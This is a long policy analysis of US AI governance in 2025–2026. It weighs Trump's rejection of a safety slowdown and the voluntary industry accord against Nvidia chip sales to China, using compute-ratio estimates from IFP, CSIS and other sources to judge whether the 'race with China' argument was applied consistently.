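By September the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for more restraint than the president would accept. On 11 September Amodei said Anthropic and its competitors must slow down. He promised outside evaluators access inside the company and asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match him, and Musk also agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

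Trump answered two days later from his resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that guardrails were possible but called the people asking for them "negative forces" who raised "things that won't happen".

Here the race argument did not help the companies that build most of America's leading models, so it is hard to argue that the president was simply repeating the industry's lines. It did help other companies. In early September, Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had told Trump in a private call that "even a month" could put the American lead over China at risk. Zuckerberg was arguing against a national AI regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices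 brokerage firms and is funded by them. AI companies would have funded the new body, and it would have set safety standards for high-risk models.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 17 September that Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had each urged Trump not to create such a body, and that the plan then did not go ahead. According to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, they told him it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Within the White House, Wiles and Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible.

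The worry about concentrated power is reasonable. Leading companies that write the standards can favor themselves, and Hassabis's employer was one of the three. A coordinated slowdown with an antitrust exemption would also have suited the companies already ahead. Either side of this dispute, or both, could include what Yandle calls bootleggers, who support a policy because they profit from it.

Trump obtained a pledge from company executives instead of setting up a regulator. At a White House lunch on 29 September, the executives agreed to a one-page accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start'* that Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped to gather support. The accord calls for four layers of safety controls but has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The idea had come up the week before, when Zuckerberg sat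 beside the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi. According to James (2026), in *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges 'Tremendous Self-Policing' Among 'Super Intelligence' Companies*, Trump said he was relying on the companies' "tremendous self-policing", although he was also considering a ten-member board to oversee the industry.

### The dates side by side

| When | Safety rules | Chips and China |
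|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws (1 July). Trump's AI Action Plan then discouraged state regulation. | Officials promised Nvidia licences for the H20 (14 July). |
| December 2025 | Trump signed the order against state AI laws (11 December). | Trump approved sales of the H200 (8 December). |
| May and June 2026 | Trump called off the testing order (21 May), then signed one with a shorter window (2 June). | Trump reportedly approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, and Commerce took none. |
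| September 2026 | Trump rejected a slowdown (13 September) and announced a voluntary accord (29 September). | Trump gave a state dinner for Xi in the week before the accord. |

The two December decisions are informative because Trump made both himself, and no news about China in the three days between them explains why he would protect the US lead in one case and put it at risk by selling to China in the other. The timing alone would show little, since the administration made decisions about AI almost every month and some were bound to fall close together.

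The July 2025 decisions are weaker evidence because the Senate made one and the administration made the other. Trump's own part in the events of May 2026 was consistent, although they look like another contradiction. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, he agreed that month both to act against smuggling and to drop a testing scheme that he thought would slow American companies. Someone who wants the United States to build the most powerful AI first could do both.

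### Consistency

The 2025 defence bill provides a clearer test than the timing of events. White House officials wanted it to include preemption of state AI laws and to leave out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. A government racing to build the most powerful AI should have wanted both measures. If the goal was market share, it would have wanted preemption and the freedom to sell chips abroad, which also suited Nvidia. The bill is therefore evidence against the idea that a race for capability guided the White House, but it doesn't show whether officials were acting on the diffusion argument or doing the chip industry a favour.

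Trump's treatment of Mythos is hard to reconcile with either kind of race. For security reasons, his White House limited how many customers an American company could serve, and it set no deadline for lifting the limit. That same spring, he rejected a voluntary 90-day review as too great a threat to the lead. Different officials may have made the two choices. Even so, he seems to have accepted a large delay that his own staff controlled and rejected a smaller one that they would have had to put in writing.

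Sacks is more consistent than Trump, because most of what he has said fits one idea. He defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and under that definition chip sales and light regulation are compatible. But Kahn describes him as also seeing a potentially existential race to develop advanced capabilities, and such a race would make selling the chips to China much harder to justify.

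Bessent's positions are harder to reconcile. He backed the order on state laws, wanted the testing order signed, defended releasing the H20 as part of a bargain, and later pressed Lutnick over Megaspeed. He may think that tests and smuggling controls protect a lead with little burden and that chip sales are useful in negotiations. That view is coherent, though "pass/fail" was a poor description of it.

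Zuckerberg told Trump that a month of delay could endanger the US lead. If so, chip sales that give China extra months should worry him more, yet a trade group representing Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has resisted tighter chip controls. Musk, by contrast, applied the same reasoning to chips. He reportedly opposed the testing order, and in November he sided with the officials who wanted tougher action on chip diversion. This also suited xAI, which competes with Chinese developers for customers and has no chips to sell them.

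### Cost

Spending on lobbying is weak evidence that a company believes its own argument. Meta would gain from lighter rules whether or not China was about to overtake the United States, so its $85 million reflects how much the rules mattered to Meta. A campaign against regulation costs a sincere company and a cynical one the same, unlike the degree in Spence's example, which is harder for less able workers to earn.

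Donations do not distinguish the two sides either. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Altman, who later supported the testing scheme that Trump cancelled. Each gift was less than half a percent of the $239 million the fund raised.

Trump took some political risk with his position. More than 60 of his political allies, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter in May 2026 urging him to require tests of powerful models. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 79% favoured testing before release. The institute had an interest in the result, but Kahn notes that other polls also find most Republicans fearful of AI. If Trump had only been following his voters, he would have signed the May draft. His decision not to sign is some evidence that he really dislikes AI regulation,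 but deference to technology executives would explain it about equally well.

Anthropic lost customers, at least for a time, through its restraint with Mythos. Its call in September for everyone to slow down required a smaller sacrifice, because a company that slows down along with its competitors doesn't fall behind them. The signers of Zuckerberg's accord gave up almost nothing, since nobody can be fined for breaking it.

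### Audience

Zuckerberg made the same argument to the Senate in 2018 and to Trump in a private phone call in 2026. The call is weak evidence that he believes the argument, because a lobbyist using the race as cover would also want to persuade the president. Suppose the chance of his making the argument on such a call is 0.9 if he believes it and 0.8 if he does not. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. A private memo or internal Meta emails could provide much stronger evidence.

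Companies campaigning publicly against AI rules talked mostly about China, but Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly told Trump that the body Hassabis proposed would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They were evidently thinking about commercial rivalry, though it may have been an extra reason rather than the real one. Zuckerberg also gave Trump the China argument.

Sacks reportedly told officials at the briefings that he would not oppose the testing scheme, then told the president that it would become a licensing regime. He could have changed his mind in between, or judged that his objections would carry more weight with Trump than with the officials who had spent weeks negotiating the text. His reasons after the call stayed the same through the June negotiations, so he probably kept from the officials his intention to object, not a different motive.

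## How much of the American lead each policy puts at stake

In May 2026, five months after approving the H200 sale, Trump cancelled the testing order because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. The proportion test requires an estimate of how much of that lead each decision put at stake. Compute is the most convenient unit because analysts can convert both chip sales and the burden of safety testing into it. But it measures the race for the most powerful AI, so someone who cares only about market share could accept all the estimates and still want to sell the chips.

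### Stocks and yearly additions

A country's stock of compute is the total computing power of the AI chips in its data centres at one moment. Its yearly additions are the computing power it installs in a year.

Analysts disagree about how far the United States leads China in its stock of AI chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled ones. That is a lead of about three to one, but the estimate counts weak and strong chips equally, and more than half of China's were models that Nvidia had made less powerful for the Chinese market. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants strict chip controls, put the American lead in AI supercomputing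 capacity at five to one. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) put the lead in total compute at between 9 and 12 to 1.

Some inputs are very uncertain. For example, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum Kessler gave Congress.

The American lead in yearly chip additions is larger. IFP measured chips in "B300 equivalents", after Nvidia's best chip of 2025, and forecast that American-designed chips would total 6.89 million of these in 2026, against 167,000 for Chinese-designed chips. If three quarters of the American-designed chips stay in the United States, that is 5.17 million, or 31 times the Chinese total. Adding that many would more than double the American stock in a year, so a policy that changes yearly additions would soon change the stock as well.

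### The three chips

Nvidia has sold or tried to sell China three main chips since 2025: the H20, the H200 and the B30A. The table lists the H200's total processing performance, about 15,800, as its export control score. That score is the chip's speed, 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations a second, multiplied by eight. The table's speeds come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and its prices from several IFP reports. The B30A's figures are what the press expected before Trump refused the sale.

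| Chip | Trillion calculations a second, 8-bit | 4-bit | Export control score | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | not supported | 2,400 | $10,000–13,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | not supported | 15,800 | $27,000 (to Chinese buyers) |
| B30A | 2,500 | 7,500 | 30,000 | $22,500 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | $53,000 |

The H200's performance score is below the January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000, while the B30A's is above it and nearly twice the H200's. With eight-bit numbers, however, the B30A is only about a quarter faster, and in late 2025 IFP found no company getting the full benefit of four-bit arithmetic when training large models. The gap between the chip Trump refused and the one he approved was therefore smaller in practice than the difference in their scores.

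The cost of a whole data centre matters more than the strength of a single chip. IFP estimated that matching a cluster of B300s would cost a Chinese company about 20% more with B30As and about 50% more with H200s. It expected the Chinese government to pay part of the extra cost.

### What large sales could do

IFP worked out nine scenarios for B30A sales in 2026, based on how many chips reach China and whether chipmakers can raise production to meet the extra demand. If they cannot, every chip sold to China is one that another customer does not get.

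| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US lead in additions if production can grow | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned American output | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Sales by all American chip companies, for up to 45% of their revenue | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

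The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the stockpiling of 2024, when some makers of chipmaking equipment got over 40% of their revenue from China. For smuggling, IFP started with another think tank's estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and assumed that the same share of output would be smuggled in 2026.

The last row is an extreme case, because in it Google and Amazon sell chips they normally only rent out. All the scenarios assume that Beijing lets the chips in.

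For the H200, IFP started from a lead of between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1 with no exports or smuggling, depending on how much American companies use four-bit arithmetic. Unlimited sales would cut this to between 6.7 to 1 and about 1.3 to 1.

The January rule limits sales through its 50% cap. The think tank IFP estimated that limit in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumed that about half were H200s and that three quarters of those went to American data centres. Half of those American H200s is roughly 800,000 chips. Adding a comparable AMD chip brings the total to about 817,000, and IFP thought the true limit was probably no higher than one million.

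Phillips-Robins and Tan wrote that the rule could allow as many as two million sales, but did not show a calculation. IFP's lower figure is easier to check. That figure is also unlikely to grow much, because the cap rises only when American customers buy more H200s, and they now prefer newer chips.

IFP said that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. Measured by the export control score, a million H200s equal about 264,000 B300s, which is 1.6 times IFP's October forecast of Chinese output. By either estimate, a million H200s would be more than a year of Chinese production.

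### What testing and disclosure laws cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety rules, tried to estimate their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

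Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and that OpenAI might need $25 million to do similar work itself. He compared the $25 million with a training cost of at least $25 billion for OpenAI's next major model, which makes testing about a thousandth of the total. People he knew at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for demands that might come later, such as outside audits.

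The "1 to 2%" estimate is based on one writer's guess at two budgets, a forecast of one training cost, and some private conversations. It depends heavily on the training cost. For a model that cost $2.5 billion to train, the same $25 million would be 1% of that cost, and the adjustment for staff and delay would raise it to 10%. Alexander said he might be wrong by a factor of ten. I have found no careful study of the question, which is odd given how often companies and officials have said that such laws threaten the American lead.

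The companies that lobby against these laws know what their own testing costs and could publish better figures.

### One formula for both policies

Let *A* be American compute and *B* Chinese compute, *c* the share of American compute lost to safety rules, and *s* the compute that American companies sell to China. The American lead is then

R = A(1 − c) / (B + s)

If *A* = 10 and *B* = 1, close to the middle of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, the lead is 10 to 1 with no rules and no sales. Sales of *s* = 1.5 cut it to 10/2.5, or 4 to 1. Without any sales, a safety rule would have to waste 60% of American compute to cut the lead as much, since 10(1 − *c*) = 4 when *c* = 0.6. At Alexander's figure of 2%, the lead would still be 9.8 to 1.

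A rule that wastes a share *c* of American compute does as much damage to the lead as selling China an amount *s* when *c* = *s*/(*B* + *s*), where *B* is the compute China already has. The equation doesn't include the amount of American compute, so the damage from sales depends on their size relative to *B*. By the same equation, the smuggling in IFP's scenario does as much damage to the lead in yearly additions as a rule that wasted 62% of American compute. Alexander put the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for policing chips at about $50 million a year.

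To convert *s* into chips, we need China's stock measured in H200s. IFP estimated that Nvidia chips equal to 3.34 million B300s were in use at the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about 63% of American output. Together these imply the equivalent of about 5.3 million B300s for all American designs, with about 4 million in the United States. If the American lead is 10 to 1, China has the equivalent of 400,000 B300s, or about 1.5 million H200s. Selling China one million H200s would cut the lead to 6 to 1, and selling two million would cut it to 4.3 to 1. A 2% safety rule would reduce the lead as much as selling about 31,000 H200s.

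Phillips-Robins and Tan would let the lead fall to 8 or 9 to 1. An 8-to-1 floor would allow sales of about 375,000 H200s, less than half of IFP's estimate for the January rule. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the lead is below 10 to 1, which might mean no H200 sales at all.

The formula understates the damage if sales also take chips from American buyers. An H200 uses six stacks of a scarce kind of memory and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight, so 100,000 H200s could displace 75,000 B200s. IFP calculated that the United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. In the example with *s* = 1.5, the lead would fall to about 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. This loss is a maximum, and it applies to newly made chips. IFP found only weak evidence that selling the 700,000 H200s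 Nvidia already had in stock would deprive American customers of chips.

### What Nvidia actually sold

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending in October 2026. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. This is consistent with AsiaOne's report that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Earlier sales were negligible. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* quotes Kress telling investors that Nvidia had licences but had "yet to generate any revenue" from them.

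Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the same quarter, so China accounted for about 2% of it. In IFP's mildest scenario for legal B30A sales, China accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue. By the formula, 89,000 H200s lower the American lead from 10 to 1 to about 9.4 to 1, the same as a safety rule that wasted 5.6% of American compute. That is only three to six times Alexander's estimate for testing and disclosure laws.

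Beijing was the main reason for the shortfall. About 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These chips would be worth about $16 billion, and Nvidia's reported sales cannot include most of them. If Beijing let them all in, the lead would fall to about 6.9 to 1.

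Officials could not know in December 2025 how many chips Beijing would accept, so the proportion test should use the number they expected and allowed. Some wanted a chip good enough for Beijing to let in, so for them the test should use something close to the full million. An official who expected Beijing to refuse could regard the approval as nearly harmless, but would also have had little reason to expect revenue or market share from it.

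### Reviews measured in months

A government review before release delays a model, so comparing it with a chip sale requires converting a lead in compute into months. Alexander equated a tenfold lead with one to two years. IFP noted that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a lead of *R* to 1 is worth roughly 17 × log₁₀(*R*) months.

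| Policy | Lead in compute afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure laws (*c* = 2%) | 9.8 to 1 | 5 days |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, about 89,000 H200s | 9.4 to 1 | 13 days |
| 30-day review | 10 to 1 | up to 1 month |
| 90-day review | 10 to 1 | up to 3 months |
| One million H200s | 6.0 to 1 | 3.8 months |
| Two million H200s | 4.3 to 1 | 6.3 months |

On these numbers, the sales that Trump allowed in December 2025 put about 25 times as much of the lead at stake as the testing and disclosure laws he attacked three days later. The sales would still put more at stake even if the estimates were off by fairly large amounts. If China's stock is twice as large as assumed, a million H200s would shorten the lead by about two months. If Alexander's 2% should be 10%, the laws would shorten it by about 24 days. Opponents of the laws may be trying to stop more burdensome ones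 that could follow. That is a reasonable aim, but they should say so instead of warning that the present laws could lose America the race.

The objection to a 90-day review is much easier to defend. Three months is nearly as much of the lead as selling a million H200s would give up, so someone who cared strongly about the lead could reasonably oppose the May draft. The same person should have opposed the H200 sale about as strongly. If even one month could matter, as Zuckerberg warned, then selling 215,000 H200s should raise a similar concern, and that is roughly a quarter of what IFP thought the January rule would allow.

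The figures for reviews are maximums, partly because the scheme was voluntary. A company can also train its next model while officials test the last one, so a 90-day wait pushes the whole series of releases back by three months once, rather than by three months for each model. Chinese developers learn from American models after release, so a delay holds them back as well.

How much a delay matters depends on the gap between the two countries' models. If it is 17 months, a 90-day review uses up 18% of it and a 30-day review 6%. But the gap between released models can be much shorter than the gap in compute suggests, since DeepSeek's R1 matched a leading American model within months. If the gap is only six months, a 90-day review uses up half of it and a 30-day review a sixth. Trump's cut from 90 days to 30 therefore protected much more of the lead than removing disclosure laws could.

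### Where the comparison fails

Compute is a poor measure of how rules on everyday uses of AI affect the American lead. Under Colorado's law, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people must assess it every year for discrimination, tell those affected and let them appeal. This burdens thousands of users, some of whom may decide to do without AI. Alexander thinks safety laws barely affect the lead, but he considers this kind of law a threat because he expects China to compete mainly by using slightly weaker models in factories, drones and public services. Trump's opposition to the Colorado law could therefore pass the proportion test even if his opposition to disclosure laws does not. Chip sales affect this contest too, since every use of a model takes chip time.

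Limits on the pace of development could use up far more than 2% of the lead. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, the lead would shrink by 12 of its 17 months, about twice as much as it would from selling two million H200s. The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 was much less drastic, but it covered only American companies, so the race argument is a serious objection to it. Most people who want a complete pause want China to join it by treaty, according to Astral Codex Ten. A pause that both sides observed would leave the lead roughly unchanged.

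National totals can also be misleading. Harithas argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American laboratories, and that it could already build clusters of 100,000 chips. If he is right, selling 10,000 H200s to each of several internet companies would change little, while selling a few hundred thousand to a single developer could matter more than one would expect from the ratio.

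The conversion into months assumes that AI advances at a steady pace. If AI systems begin to do much of the research and the pace doubles, a 90-day delay would set a country back as much as a six-month delay would have before. That would strengthen the case against long reviews. It would also strengthen the case against selling chips, because the number of AI researchers a country can run would depend on how much compute it has.

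## The strategic case for selling the chips

Selling China a million H200s would cut the American lead in compute by almost four months, but David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan did not think compute was the right measure. Their diffusion argument was that refusing to sell would drive Chinese developers to Huawei.

### The diffusion argument in full

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a proprietary set of programming tools. A company that trains its models on these chips builds up code and expertise that depend on CUDA. To switch to Huawei's chips, it would have to rewrite much of that code for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Huawei improves CANN partly by learning from customers what breaks, so when a Chinese company stays with Nvidia, Huawei loses that feedback as well as the sale.

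Selling the chips to China could also affect chip sales in other countries. Chinese developers publish many models that anyone can run, and a model tuned for Nvidia's chips gives users elsewhere a reason to buy those chips. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Sales also bring in money, some of which Nvidia can spend on research. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe a policy of "strategic obsolescence", under which the United States sells China powerful but outdated chips and keeps the newest ones. Sacks and Huang expected this policy to bring in revenue for Nvidia and the government and to create lasting dependence on American software.

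Without some limit, the diffusion argument would justify selling China everything. A sensible limit is a chip somewhat better than the best one Huawei can supply, which in December 2025 was the Ascend 910C. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, so it performed at least 1.7 times as well as the 910C. The stronger B30A was better than Nvidia needed to beat Huawei. Trump could therefore have been following a single strategy when he refused the B30A and approved the H200.

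Opposing state AI laws also fits this strategy, because anything that makes American models more expensive or delays their release gives foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese models.

### What each explanation predicts

The sales can also be defended, without any theory about Huawei, as a way to protect the supply of rare earths from China. China's controls on rare earths temporarily shut some American factories in 2025 and pushed Trump into cutting tariffs, according to TTNews' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. If another shutdown would do more damage than losing a few months' lead in AI, selling chips to prevent it could be good strategy. Under the divided-government explanation, by contrast, officials who cared about the minerals and officials who cared about the lead were pulling policy in different directions, and nobody had to weigh one against the other.

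| What happens | Diffusion argument predicts | Bargaining predicts | Divided government predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government chooses which chips to sell | Chips a little better than Huawei's | Whatever Beijing most wants, in return for something | A compromise between offices |
| Beijing discourages purchases | Officials offer better terms or give up the policy | Officials offer Beijing something else | No agreed response |
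| Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad | Officials welcome it, at least for older chips | Officials tolerate it while the truce lasts | Some offices try to stop it |
| Tighter rules follow | Only after sales fail to hold back Huawei | When talks fail or officials want leverage | When a different office takes control |

### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

Trump thought the H200 was less of a security risk because Huawei had comparable systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials were probably thinking of Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 of its chips to compete with an Nvidia rack of 72. McGuire replied that Huawei could not make many of them. Even on assumptions very favourable to Huawei, he expected it to build fewer than 5,000 by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems.

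The few million chips that officials expected Huawei to make in 2026 would have made little difference to this. McGuire estimates that two million would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. At that rate, three million would supply about 6%.

The shortage also weakens the claim that American sales deprive Huawei of revenue. Suppose Chinese companies want five million chips a year and Huawei can make one million (these numbers are invented). If Nvidia sells them another million, they are still three million short, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Nvidia would take sales from Huawei only once Chinese demand was nearly satisfied. A defender of the policy could answer that Huawei would have to lower its prices before then, and that Chinese companies would assign their best engineers to CUDA. Both effects are plausible, but they are slower and weaker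 than taking away Huawei's customers.

Critics of the sales also made a bad forecast about Chinese competition. In October 2025, Smith and Burack (2025) argued in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* that banning sales would not send Chinese companies to a domestic competitor because there wasn't one. Both work at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank usually friendly to Trump. Nine months later, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips had taken more than half of the home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company, to dominate AI servers there. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share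 was hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

These reports are the best evidence for the diffusion argument, because Chinese companies did turn to domestic chips when they could not easily get American ones. However, Huawei does not need to make many chips to outsell a competitor that is barely present in China. After four years of controls, Nvidia also still led in training the most advanced models, the work for which Chinese developers most need CUDA.

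Huawei's schedule supports McGuire's claim about chip quality. He wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until it released the Ascend 960 in late 2027. In September 2026, Huawei still planned to sell the 960 in 2027. If the purpose was to stay a little ahead of Huawei, selling the H200 could have achieved that for almost two years.

The claim that sales to China fund research has little support so far. In its best quarter for licensed sales, Nvidia earned about 2% of its data centre revenue from China. Smith and Burack quoted Huang as saying that "everything is sold out", which Nvidia later tried to qualify. If he was right, a newly made chip sold to China replaces a sale to someone else and pays for no extra research. The H200s Nvidia already had in stock are an exception. The argument would be stronger if China again provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue,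 as McGuire says it did before the controls, but that depends on Beijing.

### China's answer

Lutnick made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" in July 2025. The same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The timing doesn't show that his remark caused the summons, but a strategy of creating dependence is harder to carry out after a cabinet member has stated it publicly.

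Wang and Delach, student analysts at a Georgetown University research centre, surveyed how Chinese state media and commentators argued over whether to buy the H200. Supporters said that China had the engineers and the ideas but lacked computing power, so refusing the chips would leave its developers further behind. Opponents said that Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025 and could do the same again. They feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed them, and that foreign hardware might allow surveillance or a remote shutdown. They also warned that the more code Chinese companies wrote for CUDA, the harder it would be to stop using it.

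The opponents in China therefore agree with Sacks that American chips would create dependence and hold back Huawei. Their agreement is good evidence that the chips would have these effects, because they have no interest in supporting an American sales pitch. It is also why the strategy has failed, since Beijing decides what its companies may import.

By early 2026 the Chinese government had authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy a combined 400,000 H200s and was considering a rule that would tie each order to purchases of Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August. James reported that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November far more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong than had entered the mainland.

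Beijing refused the H20 and also restricted the much stronger H200, so it probably wanted self-sufficiency more than better chips. McGuire had judged the H20 refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell, since Smith and Burack noticed that it left open the possibility of buying the B30A, a Blackwell chip, while banning weaker Nvidia chips.

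The United States' October 2022 restrictions on AI chips did not start China's campaign to replace foreign technology. Smith and Burack count more than $150 billion of spending on a domestic chip industry since 2014. Xi launched "Made in China 2025", a plan to replace foreign technology, in 2015, and ordered "import substitution" in 2020. In 2025 he told officials to build an "autonomously controllable" AI industry.

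Defenders of the sales can reply that Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia throughout those years, despite what Xi told them, and that the controls gave Huawei the customers that government plans had failed to win for it. This is their best reply, and the market figures for 2026 support it. But Beijing now enforces the preference for Chinese chips at the border, so allowing American sales again does not bring back the old market.

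People also draw opposite conclusions from China's AI+ Initiative, which focuses on spreading AI through industry. That focus fits Krishnan's case for selling, which measures success by market share. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* treats the same plan as a reason not to sell, because H200s would supply the computing power to carry it out.

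### The truce

Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, called the H200 arrangement a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". That supports the view that the sale was part of a bargain with China, as do Lutnick's and Bessent's statements about rare earths in July 2025. In December 2025 the two governments were still settling the details of China's rare earth licences, and China had not yet made the farm purchases it had promised, so Trump had a reason to please Xi even if he got nothing new in return that week.

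But the H200 was an odd thing to offer, because Xi really wanted access to chipmaking tools so that China could make its own chips, Laila Khawaja, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Technologies, told Bloomberg. If Trump had cared only about the truce, he would have had reason to offer the tools. Withholding them makes sense if he also wanted to hold Huawei back. Like the refusal to sell Blackwell chips, it suggests that the race limited what he would trade.

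Trading chips for minerals also encourages China to demand more. Wu Xinbo, a Shanghai professor who has advised China's Foreign Ministry, expected Beijing to use its leverage to seek concessions over Taiwan. The trade is good strategy only if the United States uses the time it gains to find other supplies of rare earths.

Trump may also not have seen China mainly as a rival. Ryan Hass, a former American diplomat, called the H200 decision "unconscionable" for anyone who measures power by AI superiority, but thought Trump cared more about American business and avoiding conflict. The administration's National Security Strategy had just stopped naming China as the main foreign policy challenge and called for a "mutually advantageous" economic relationship. That view is consistent with selling the chips but harder to reconcile with Trump's order against state AI laws, which described a race with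 adversaries for supremacy.

The truce and the diffusion argument also conflict. Washington can use the chips in negotiations only if it might withhold them, but Chinese companies won't build on American chips unless they expect to keep getting them. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary easing could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused. By stopping H20 sales in April 2025 and allowing them again in July, Trump may have gained something in the talks, but he also gave Chinese companies a reason to prefer Huawei.

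Disagreement within the government explains some of what the other two readings leave out. According to Wang and Delach, the State Department held up H200 licences in February 2026 while it pressed for tighter conditions. The Atlantic Council describes the decision to approve the H200 but not Blackwell as a compromise between officials who wanted market share and officials who feared losing the technological lead. A careful supporter of diffusion would have chosen the same policy, and the reported comparison with Huawei suggests that strategy played some part in the decision.

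### November 2026

The administration's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is the hardest decision to reconcile with the diffusion argument. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes its software for CUDA and spends money that might have gone to Huawei, while the chips stay out of China. Washington can also cut off access to rented chips more easily than to chips sold to China. Someone who wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology should prefer renting out chips to selling them.

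The rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a score of 12 million. About 760 H200s, or 200 of Nvidia's B300s, have that combined export control score. Someone who favoured selling only outdated chips would have wanted to stop Chinese companies renting B300s but not H200s, yet the threshold counts both. The rule also affects Beijing's requirement that Chinese companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

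Other parts of the rule do fit a strategy against Huawei. They make it harder for chip designers without American approval to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. According to McGuire, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, made nearly three million chip components for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls. Closing that route limits Huawei without giving Chinese developers anything. Anyone who sells chips to China to weaken Huawei should want such measures at least as much as the sales.

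In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), still used the language of diffusion, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology". The best explanation is that the government was divided, since the Commerce Department had favoured selling and other offices wrote the rule.

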